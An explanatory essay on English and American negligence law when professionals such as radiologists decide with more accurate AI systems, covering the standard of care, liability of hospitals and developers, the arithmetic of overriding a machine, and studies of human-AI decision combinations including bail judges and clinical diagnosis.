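# Human Control, Liability and the Standard of Care When AI Decides Better

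## What does the law ask of someone who decides with a machine's help?

Professionals now make many decisions with the help of AI systems, and in some tasks the system is right more often than the person using it. English and American law still treat the decision as the person's. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan as clear, but a program with a better record than hers at finding lung tumours flags a spot on it. The hospital won't send a report to the patient's doctor until the radiologist signs it, so she has to choose between the two readings.

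The radiologist has the final say, meaning the legal and practical power to accept or reject the program's answer before it takes effect. If she overrides the program and signs the scan off as clear, and there was a tumour, the patient will want to know why she ignored the warning. If she defers and the spot turns out to be an old scar, the patient has gone through a biopsy that she approved. Across thousands of patients the program, by assumption, makes fewer mistakes than she does, which is a reason for her to defer every time. But if she always defers, she contributes little to the report beyond legal responsibility for it.

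Few courts have decided a case like hers. The main English guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led group chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge of England and Wales. Its statement does not bind any court, but the taskforce points out that English judges have adopted its earlier ones, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. The taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with most harm from AI, so that law is the place to start.

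### What the patient has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to establish four elements: that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than the law requires, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates, such as bodily injury. Lawyers call this last element damage. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) gives the taskforce's version, which also requires that the harm was foreseeable.

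Doctors owe their patients a duty of care, and a cancer that has grown for a year is plainly damage, so the dispute would be over breach and causation. The patient has to prove each on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

A claim can fail on causation alone. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a Scottish appeal to the UK Supreme Court, a cardiologist neither prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs to a man with chest pains nor discussed them with him, and the man died. The lower courts found no negligence. They added, according to the Supreme Court's summary, that the family would have lost anyway, because it had not proved that the omission caused the death. The radiologist's patient must also prove causation. If the tumour was already past treatment on the day of the scan, a careless reading may not have changed the outcome.

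The patient must also show what would probably have happened with proper care, which Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes as hard when nobody can reproduce what the program would have answered. In this case the flag is on file, but if the radiologist had never run the program, an expert would need to reconstruct its answer, perhaps from a version that the maker has since replaced.

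### How courts set a professional's standard of care

The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person in the same role. It is objective, so a court compares a defendant radiologist with a reasonably competent one, regardless of the defendant's own experience or temperament. But special knowledge counts against the person who has it, as Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. A court would presumably treat the AI's flag the same way. Once the flag is on the screen, the court would compare the defendant with a competent radiologist who has seen both the scan and the warning, which weakens the defence that the spot was easy to miss.

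Judges cannot read scans, so they rely on the medical profession's standards. Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if that body is a minority. In that case, a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital had given him without a relaxant drug and without holding him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use either precaution, and the hospital won. Similarly, some responsible radiologists might dismiss a flag on a spot that looks like scarring, while others would call the patient back for another scan, and neither group would be negligent. Courts still use the test. The judges in *McCulloch* applied it to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable enough that a doctor must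 mention them, an issue that Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat?* (2023) discusses.

Forty years after Bolam, the House of Lords, then the highest court, limited this deference. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor had failed to attend a child in respiratory distress, who later died. She said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether not doing so would have been negligent. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court need not accept a practice merely because distinguished experts defend it. Their opinion must withstand logical analysis, and they must have weighed the practice's risks against its benefits. He expected expert opinion to fail this test only rarely, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary of the case. It passed in this case, and the hospital won.

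The check still constrains the radiologist somewhat. An expert who defends ignoring the program ought to have considered how often it is right about spots like this one, and how often radiologists are. English courts have already applied Bolitho against doctors who left a diagnostic technique unused. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999), in which a small chance of very serious harm made it illogical not to refer the patient. Following guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service (NHS), is also strong evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from it without an explanation risks a finding of breach.

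American law has a blunter check on professional habit, which comes from a maritime case. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day. One master on the same route took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater because of the morning forecast and a falling barometer, and three other tows followed him. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* went on, and each lost a barge in a gale. Both tugs had radio receivers, but these were the masters' own property, "partly a toy", and neither worked. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

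The appeal came before Learned Hand, a federal judge. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held that following the custom of the trade did not excuse the tug owner. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". A radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and warned a master of dangers he could not learn about any other way.

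Hand's famous sentence went further than the facts required. He noted that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so he was siding with the careful tug owners against the careless ones. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reports that American courts generally treat doctors differently from tug owners, deciding malpractice claims by asking what other specialists would have done. That is closer to Bolam than to Hand. Whether either rule could make a more accurate program compulsory is a separate dispute.

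### Hand's formula

Fifteen years later Hand tried to state what reasonable care consists of. A barge called the *Anna C* had broken loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but nobody aboard noticed the leak. Her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, twenty-one hours before she broke away. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the owner's duty depend on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

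B < P × L

Suppose a second look at a flagged spot costs £30 of the radiologist's time. Of the flagged scans she has read as clear, 1 in 100 contains a tumour that the second look would catch, and late diagnosis does £50,000 worth of harm. P × L is then £500, far more than the £30 burden, so skipping the second look is negligent. If the only way to settle the matter is a biopsy whose cost and risks come to £900, the burden exceeds £500 and she may reasonably decline to order it. A program with fewer false alarms would raise P, because a larger share of its flags would mark real tumours. At 1 in 50, P × L would be £1,000, and the biopsy would also become a required precaution.

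Hand offered the algebra only to bring the idea "into relief", and he had no figures for the harbour. He also accepted that a bargee might need to go ashore, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He ruled only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

English courts weigh the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity, rather than using the formula as a test. Berz describes these factors together as "not a formula, but a framework for reasoned judgment". In medical cases, the Bolam test lets courts leave much of this weighing to a responsible body of doctors, who should already have done it.

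### The employer and the maker

The radiologist is seldom the only possible defendant. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The wrongdoer must be human. An AI system is not a legal person, as Whittaker explains, so nobody can be vicariously liable for the system's own failures. The hospital is vicariously liable only if the radiologist was careless.

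Hospitals also owe patients a duty of their own that they cannot pass to anyone else. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a group of hospitals, is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system to use. According to Clyde & Co, the taskforce thinks a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the program was defective. The trust has to choose suitable tools and train the staff who use them. After paying the patient, it can try to recover the money from the developer through an indemnity in the purchase contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

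Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for the harm that the defect causes. Under the English statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the claimant need not show that anyone was careless, which makes this route attractive to a patient who cannot fault the doctor. But Parliament wrote the Act with goods in mind, and a program supplied purely as software probably falls outside it. Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might therefore count as a product while a chatbot that the same radiologist consults might not. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review the Act's definition of "product".

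American courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product. Mello and Guha studied 51 decisions on physical injury from software and found that claimants struggled when they could not identify a specific design flaw, because a wrong answer from the program was not enough. Most states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design existed, which is very hard for a patient to provide when she cannot see how the model works.

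Together, these rules can leave a patient with nobody to sue successfully. Suppose the program had also marked the scan as clear, and the radiologist had reasonably relied on it. She was not careless, so the claim against her fails, and so does the vicarious liability claim against her employer. If the program is pure software, the 1987 Act probably does not help the patient, who would then have to show that the developer was careless, or that the hospital was careless in choosing the tool. Whittaker reports that the taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The taskforce is much less sure about the maker of a general-purpose model that somebody else has adapted to a use the maker did not foresee or sufficiently test.

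### Assistive and autonomous systems

All of this assumes an assistive system, in which the program recommends and the radiologist decides. In an autonomous system, the output takes effect without a person approving each decision. For example, the hospital might let the program clear every scan it rates normal and send only the rest to a radiologist. Many arrangements fall in between, and Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places them on a spectrum from AI-assisted decisions to systems that decide and act under human oversight.

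People often describe the middle of that spectrum as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, each of the machine's decisions. These two roles demand very different things of the person. A radiologist who must sign every report at least has a chance to form a view of each scan, while one who can only halt a queue may never open most of them.

Where a system sits on the spectrum affects who is likely to pay. Berz observes that early writers on AI liability treated the systems as replacements for people, and so concentrated on product liability and developers' duties. She thinks this fits medicine badly because most medical AI supports a professional who still decides, so a lawsuit would naturally focus on that professional's negligence. Contracts can also shift liability toward the professional. Mello and Guha mention an American court that dismissed a claim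 against a software developer partly because the licence gave physicians the final decision.

Legal Futures lists the main duties that the taskforce expects of someone who uses an assistive system. They should investigate the system before relying on it, make sure that someone has tested it for the task, be able to explain broadly how it works, and watch its outputs for errors and bias. A professional who does not oversee the outputs at all is likely to be negligent. Clyde & Co advises clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. The radiologist who disagrees needs at least as good a note, given how courts treat unexplained departures from guidelines.

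This kind of oversight requires a person who can tell a good output from a bad one. In *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, a lecture to negligence lawyers, Vos (2024) warned that machines are likely to become so capable that their work will be hard and expensive, and perhaps impossible, for people to check.

### Careful conduct and good results

The standard of care describes conduct. A field's performance standard is how good its decisions actually are, measured by outcomes such as correct diagnoses or crashes avoided. If a radiologist reads a scan with proper care and still misses a tumour, the patient has no claim against her. If another radiologist glances at the scan for three seconds and guesses right, she has been careless, but the patient again has no claim because there is no damage.

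AI can widen the gap between conduct and results, because it raises the results a field could reach before it changes what competent professionals do. Berz cites a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, made on some 2,100 realistic written cases, in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85 per cent of the doctors. Groups that mixed people and AI did better still. This is a finding about performance, and it does not make those doctors negligent, just as a driver is not negligent merely for being worse than average.

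Part of the confusion arises because lawyers use the phrase "standard of care" in two senses. Berz separates the benchmark, a reasonable person in the defendant's position, from the acts that this benchmark requires at a given time. The benchmark stays the same, but the required acts change as tools and expectations change. Better performance by machines can change them in the ways already described, when doctors alter their accepted practice, a guideline recommends the tool, or a judge finds the old practice illogical. Until one of those things happens, a radiologist may lawfully perform less well than the program would on its own.

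Even a court that wanted to tie the standard of care to a program's performance would need to know which performance to measure. Vos asked how anyone could decide that a professional takes due care in using a program that is 99 per cent accurate but not one that is 95 per cent accurate, and added that accuracy does not lie on a linear scale. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a program that calls every scan clear is 99 per cent accurate but misses every tumour. A judge who hears that a program is more accurate than a radiologist still has to find out for which patients that is true, and which kinds of mistake each makes, before using the figure to decide what the radiologist should have done about one spot on one scan.

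## Why might keeping people in control mean more liability and poorer results?

Suppose the hospital has settled which figures to trust, and for the scans it handles the program really is right more often than the radiologist. There is then an argument that leaving her with the final say is bad both for her and for her patients:

1. On this task the machine is more accurate, on average, than the person.
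2. Nobody can tell in advance which overrides will be right.
3. Whoever has the final say answers for the outcome.
4. So a person who keeps the final say answers for the machine's decisions and accepts poorer results than the machine alone would give.

The claims about accuracy and overrides are factual, and a hospital could check both by counting. The claim about who is liable is legal, and it is too strong as worded, because negligence law holds professionals liable for careless conduct rather than for every bad outcome. Even if all these claims are true, concluding that the hospital should hand the decision to the AI also requires the moral premise that people ought to choose whichever arrangement gives the best results on average. Someone who wants a person in charge for other reasons can reject that premise and accept the rest.

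### A thousand scans

Take 1,000 scans that each need a yes or a no, where yes means that the patient should have further tests.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 660 | 240 |
| **Machine wrong** | 40 | 60 |

The machine is right in 900 cases and the person in 700. Because there are only two possible answers, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore differ only when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 280 cases. The machine is right in 240 of those and the person in 40, or 14 per cent.

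The machine's whole advantage comes from those 280 cases, since a program that always agreed with the radiologist would also score 700. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that clinical algorithms in general can outperform physicians only by contradicting them, but that physicians do not know how to use advice that conflicts with what they believe.

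If the radiologist accepts every answer from the machine, 900 patients get the right decision. Each correct override adds one to that total and each mistaken override subtracts one. If she overrides n times and a share p of those overrides are right, the total changes by

n × (2p − 1)

which is a gain only if p is more than a half. Say she overrides 60 times and is right in 25. She rescues 25 patients from the machine's errors, but she spoils 35 correct answers, and the total falls to 890.

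She is better than chance at spotting the machine's errors. Of her 60 overrides, 25 were right, compared with about 9 if she had picked 60 of the 280 disagreements at random. But that isn't enough to raise the total, because the machine is right in six out of every seven disagreements. If 35 of her overrides had been right, the total would have risen to 910.

| How the decision is made | Correct decisions | Errors she signs | From the machine's answers | From her own answers |
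|---|---|---|---|---|
| She works without the machine | 700 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| She accepts every answer | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 overrides, 25 right | 890 | 110 | 75 | 35 |
| 60 overrides, 35 right | 910 | 90 | 65 | 25 |

If she makes 25 successful overrides, she signs off on 110 errors, 75 of which are the machine's. She would have made 60 of those 75 herself. In the other 15, her own reading was correct but she deferred to the machine.

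The radiologist faces more liability only in comparison with an autonomous system, where she would sign nothing. Working alone, she would have signed 300 errors, so the machine has cut her exposure by almost two thirds. Her results are poorer than the machine's only if she overrides it badly. If she accepted every answer, she would lose no accuracy but would still sign 100 errors.

The threshold of one half also applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as a needless test, she should override a "no" whenever her chance of being right is better than 1 in 11, so an override can be sensible even when it is probably wrong. But a program set up with the same weights would answer "yes" more often, leaving her fewer such cases to catch.

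### Expert robots

In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, a chapter of *Robot Law*, Millar and Kerr develop the argument as it applies to what they call expert robots. Their main example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and was then adapted by IBM for hospitals. Watson's programmers could read every line of its code but could not predict its answers. Millar and Kerr compare this to the tacit knowledge of human experts, who can do things they cannot fully put into rules. They conclude that such a machine is better described as an expert, in a weak sense, than as a tool.

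They define a robot as an expert if there is strong evidence that it consistently performs a well-defined set of expert tasks and that its average results beat those of the average human expert. Because the definition requires better results, their argument applies to a particular task only once someone has shown that the robot achieves them. The comparison is also with the *average* expert, so a radiologist who is much better than her colleagues might outperform an expert robot, and the argument would then give her no reason to defer to it.

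Millar and Kerr base their case for handing over decisions on evidence-based practice, the principle that professionals should choose the option that the best available research suggests is most likely to turn out well. They call this the "normative pull" of evidence. A pharmacist feels it when recommending paracetamol for a high fever over a less effective drug. They argue that evidence that a robot gets better results than doctors exerts the same pull, so the robot should have authority over the decision instead of merely informing the doctor who makes it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* quotes a similar view from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who think that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source should align her verdicts with it.

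According to *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), doctors would be obliged to defer to AI once it surpassed them at key clinical tasks.

Evidence-based medicine does not obviously require doctors to defer to the machine. Under the definition that Millar and Kerr quote, doctors should combine research with their own clinical expertise when they treat individual patients. A drug trial shows what works for most people, and the doctor judges whether her patient resembles the people in the trial. A machine's track record is evidence of the same general kind, so somebody still has to judge whether it applies to a particular scan. But anyone who decides that it does not apply is overriding the machine, and the hospital can count how often such decisions are right.

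### Four combinations and moral luck

Millar and Kerr describe four possible outcomes of a joint decision, which correspond to the four cells of the first table. When the robot and the expert agree and the outcome is good (660 cases), there is no dispute. When they agree and the outcome is bad (60 cases), the expert looks at least as blameworthy as the robot.

In 240 cases the robot is right and the doctor is wrong. If the robot's answer is followed, the patient does well, and the doctor can justify trusting the robot by pointing to its record. If the doctor's answer is followed, the patient suffers and will ask why the doctor rejected the robot's answer when it had the better record. The doctor might reply that she had clear evidence for her answer. Millar and Kerr give this reply little weight, because in a real disagreement between experts each side finds its own reasons clear.

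In the other 40 cases the expert is right and the robot is wrong. People may find a robot's mistake harder to forgive than the same mistake by a doctor, but Millar and Kerr do not think this justifies giving the doctor authority. Before anyone knows the outcome, these 40 cases look just like the 240, so a doctor who overrides the robot and turns out to be right has benefited from moral luck.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the term "moral luck" famous in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that it covers cases where we rightly judge people for something that depends largely on factors outside their control. For example, two otherwise careful drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Most people blame that driver more, although neither controlled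 where the child was. Similarly, two radiologists might override the program for the same reason, and only one turn out to be right. On Millar and Kerr's view, she cannot use her good result to justify a decision that was no better than her colleague's.

This is convincing for a single override, but less so for a long series of them. A radiologist who is right in 35 of 60 overrides has a track record that supports her overrides just as the machine's record supports its answers, so calling her successes luck would ignore the evidence. Even the radiologist with 25 successes did much better than chance, though she would have done better still by deferring to the machine.

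### "This one is different"

The psychologist Paul Meehl proposed judging experts by this kind of record in a 1954 book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells his best-known example. A table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg and predicts that he will stay at home. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but he wanted to count how often they are right when they insist that a case is different, and to ignore them if the table does better. For the radiologist, that count is 25 out of 60.

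The evidence since then mostly supports the claim about accuracy. Recht cites a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues that covered 136 comparisons. Formulas beat clinicians by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, the two were close in 48 per cent, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6 per cent. These comparisons set people against formulas, so they do not show what happens when a person works with a formula.

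Recht thinks the way Meehl set up the contest almost guarantees the result. If yes is the correct answer for a share q of a group of cases with identical recorded data, then answering yes for the whole group scores q, and answering no scores 1 − q. The best rule is to answer yes when q is more than a half and no when it is less. Nobody who works from the same data can beat this rule when it uses the right value of q for each group. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines the best procedure.

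A clinician can still outperform the machine by knowing something missing from the data, such as the broken leg. She can also reject the score as the measure of a good decision. Recht points out that people care more about what a decision does to them than about the average, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score records. On this view, calling the machine "better" already assumes part of the moral premise. That matters most when the score omits something important, such as how much a frail patient dreads a biopsy. A patient who only wants a correct diagnosis, and knows nothing special about her own scan, still has the best chance with the method that is right most often.

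### Spotting a good override in advance

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses a philosophical version of the argument for deferring, called preemption. If a source is reliably more accurate than you, you should replace your own reasons with its answer, because mixing the two will make you wrong more often. Lange objects that users may assume an opaque system has already considered everything they know, when it has not. He would have them defer by default but hold back in four situations:

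- The question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system, as when a program tested on adults reads a child's scan.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as an old injury that explains the spot.

A radiologist can check for all of these before she knows the outcome, so she may sometimes be able to tell which overrides will be right. Allowing overrides improves a hospital's results only if more than half of them are right. Suppose that 20 of the radiologist's 60 overrides rested on evidence the program lacked, and that 16 of those were right, compared with 9 of the other 40. If the hospital had allowed only those 20, the total would have been 912 instead of 890. Experiments are needed to find out whether professionals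 can limit themselves in this way.

Some errors are easier still to spot. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, imagine three breast cancer patients. In the first case, the physician has copied the treatment history wrongly. In the second, the program misreads the images and reports very late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. In the third, the physician sees no cancer but the program finds an early one, and the physician can see how the program might have reached that result. Only the third case is a real disagreement, because in the other two somebody can find the error and correct it.

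Millar and Kerr limit their argument in much the same way. They set aside obvious malfunctions, such as Watson's televised mistake of treating Toronto as a US city. They also concentrate on decisions that leave no time to compare the reasons on each side, as in an emergency room or a car in heavy traffic. When there is time, they regard most disagreements as relatively unproblematic. A routine lung scan usually leaves time for a second look or a colleague's opinion, so their argument fully applies to it only if the disagreement remains after those checks.

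### When the track record is the only explanation

Suppose a hospital follows an expert robot and the patient comes to harm. In an ordinary claim, expert witnesses explain how the doctor reached her diagnosis and whether it was sound. Millar and Kerr observe that with the robot, perhaps nobody can explain how it reached its answer, including the people who built it. The hospital can only show that the robot has been right more often than doctors. Millar and Kerr call this a paradox, because evidence-based reasoning has led the hospital to a decision that it can explain only by the robot's track record. The patient can point to a human expert whose advice would have prevented the harm.

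The paradox is less strange if we separate the choice of a method from its result in a particular case. Doctors prescribe drugs because of trial results, often without being able to say why a drug failed a particular patient. A hospital can likewise use the robot's track record to show that adopting it was reasonable, without being able to explain why it was wrong about this patient. The track record helps the hospital less if the patient complains that somebody should have noticed a specific warning sign.

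Millar and Kerr were uneasy about where their reasoning led. They write that one of them is deeply sympathetic to doctors who would trust human intuition over the robot, like Gregory House or *Star Trek*'s Dr McCoy. They concede that this sympathy does little to settle liability if, as in the worked example, the robot is right nine times out of ten and the human seven. They also acknowledge that they gave little thought to how people might keep control alongside such robots, or why that might be good.

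### Signing an error and being negligent

Patients might challenge any of the 110 errors the radiologist signed, but the errors alone do not establish negligence. Under Massachusetts's model jury instruction, *Medical Malpractice* (2025), a radiologist who interprets a patient's X-ray has a doctor-patient relationship with that person even if they never meet, which is why the radiologist's signature matters. Under the same instruction, a bad result alone is not evidence of negligence.

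English courts take a similar view. Gregson's *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person* collects cases in which someone did the wrong thing without being negligent, on the ground that the reasonable person is only human. In *Luxmoore-May v Messenger May Baverstock* (1990), a valuer valued two oil paintings at £30 to £50. They sold at auction for £840, and later, after a suggestion that George Stubbs had painted them, for more than £88,000. The original owner sued the valuer and lost. However, the House of Lords made clear in *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1981) that an error of judgment can still be negligent.

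Even so, the radiologist may feel she has to prove herself right. Kempt and colleagues worry that disagreeing with the program shifts the burden of proof towards the physician, who must take responsibility for errors when the machine cannot. They are describing professional pressure, and in court the patient still has to prove negligence. But each of the 35 mistaken overrides would leave a record of the correct answer she rejected.

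Courts may be more lenient with someone who mistakenly overrides an AI under time pressure. In *Wooldridge v Sumner* (1962), a rider at a horse show took a corner too fast and injured a spectator. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Justice Diplock reasoned that the care expected of a competitor must allow for moments when he has no time to think. Gregson finds the same tolerance in a case where a police driver skidded into a suspected stolen car at night and seriously injured one of the suspects. If courts extend this tolerance to people working with AI, they will be most willing to excuse mistaken overrides in the rushed decisions where Millar and Kerr think the case for deferring to the machine is strongest.

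## Do people make a better machine's decisions worse by overriding them?

People who are free to overrule a machine that is better than they are make its decisions worse on average. But in the same experiments, people did much better with the machine than without it, and a minority of professionals override well enough to beat it. So the radiologist and her program can look like a success if the hospital compares them with the radiologist alone, or a failure if it compares them with the program alone.

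### Comparing a pair with its better half

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. Because the tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to classifying photographs, the paper converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

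People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, which is medium to large. But they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the radiologist does.

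One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with people from the same pool and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

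Doctors can waste even more of a machine's advantage. In a review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors working on written cases scored 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
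|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

AI scored 18 points higher than people working without it, both at judging hotel reviews and at diagnosis. With AI help, the people judging reviews closed 14 points of that gap and the doctors closed two. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison. The doctors also had a chatbot to consult rather than a verdict to accept or reject, so some of their remaining gap may come from questions they never asked it.

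The results behind Vaccaro and colleagues' average also vary widely, and they could not explain most of the variation. Many participants were students or online workers. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where combinations of people and AI did worse by 0.27. On tasks such as writing or making images, combinations did better by 0.19, but that figure comes from only 34 results, too few to rule out chance. Vaccaro and colleagues would still have people and AI work together, with each doing the parts of a task it does best. Only three of the experiments had tried this.

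### When people and AI make different mistakes

The Max Planck study that Berz cites seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, written cases that doctors had diagnosed on an online platform. They asked each model to rank its five most likely diagnoses. Adding a single doctor's answers improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor.

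A formula combined the lists. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The formula multiplied those points by a weight that reflected how accurate that kind of source had been on other cases, then added up the results for each diagnosis. Suppose a model with a weight of 1.2 puts pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a doctor with a weight of 1 names only the clot. Pneumonia scores 1.2 and the clot scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the clot ranks first.

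Combining doctors' and models' diagnoses works because the two tend to fail on different cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and an individual doctor named it in roughly a third of those. A second advantage is that, with tens of thousands of possible disorders, two wrong diagnoses will usually differ, while correct ones match. This advantage disappears with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

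Nobody in this study had the final say. The doctors never saw the models' answers, so they could not accept or reject them. Zöller and colleagues leave open whether a doctor who saw the combined list would decide better. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also favours combining independent judgements over giving people AI advice. It tests a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI answer separately and another person is consulted if they disagree. People in such a scheme contribute their knowledge, but none of them can veto the result alone.

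In Zöller and colleagues' data, adding a doctor helped the weakest model most and the strongest least. All five models are now several generations old, so a doctor could add less to today's models.

In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, reached up to 85 per cent accuracy on case studies where experienced doctors scored less than a quarter of that, according to Berz. That study compared doctors with a machine, but some later work has studied the two together. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tracked what doctors did when their first diagnosis differed from an AI agent's. The agent led them to correct wrong diagnoses, especially for diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where unaided doctors did worst. But it also led some of them to abandon correct diagnoses.

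### Judges who overrule a risk score

Participants in an experiment know that their mistakes won't hurt anyone, so it matters whether professionals override better at work. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points score, based on factors such as age and previous arrests, was used to recommend whether to release each defendant before trial. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants recommended for release and released 54 per cent of those recommended for detention.

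Bail suits this kind of study because the law gives the judges one measurable aim. They are supposed to release most defendants while limiting how many miss a court date or get arrested again, and they may not consider anything else. Outcomes are still hard to compare. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court. A judge who releases very few people will also see little misconduct, even if she predicts it badly.

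Angelova and colleagues dealt with the second problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

They estimated the missing outcomes using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Suppose that one judge releases 80 per cent of the defendants below a certain risk score, and 14 per cent of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90 per cent of similar defendants, and the misconduct rate is 15 per cent. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone below the score gives 16 per cent, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the court followed the algorithm. The real calculation uses many judges and many cut-offs. Without the near-random assignment, the data would be consistent with any share of judges doing worse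 than the algorithm, from none to 98 per cent.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by tossing a coin. The radiologist's overrides in the earlier example also made the overall results worse, but they were better than chance.

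The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the score left out. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

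Letting only the good judges override would require knowing who they are, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show this reliably. Each judge had on average about 610 cases and 110 overrides, and a hospital might need years to collect as many for one radiologist. The hospital would at least be able to follow up both the patients she sends home and those she recalls.

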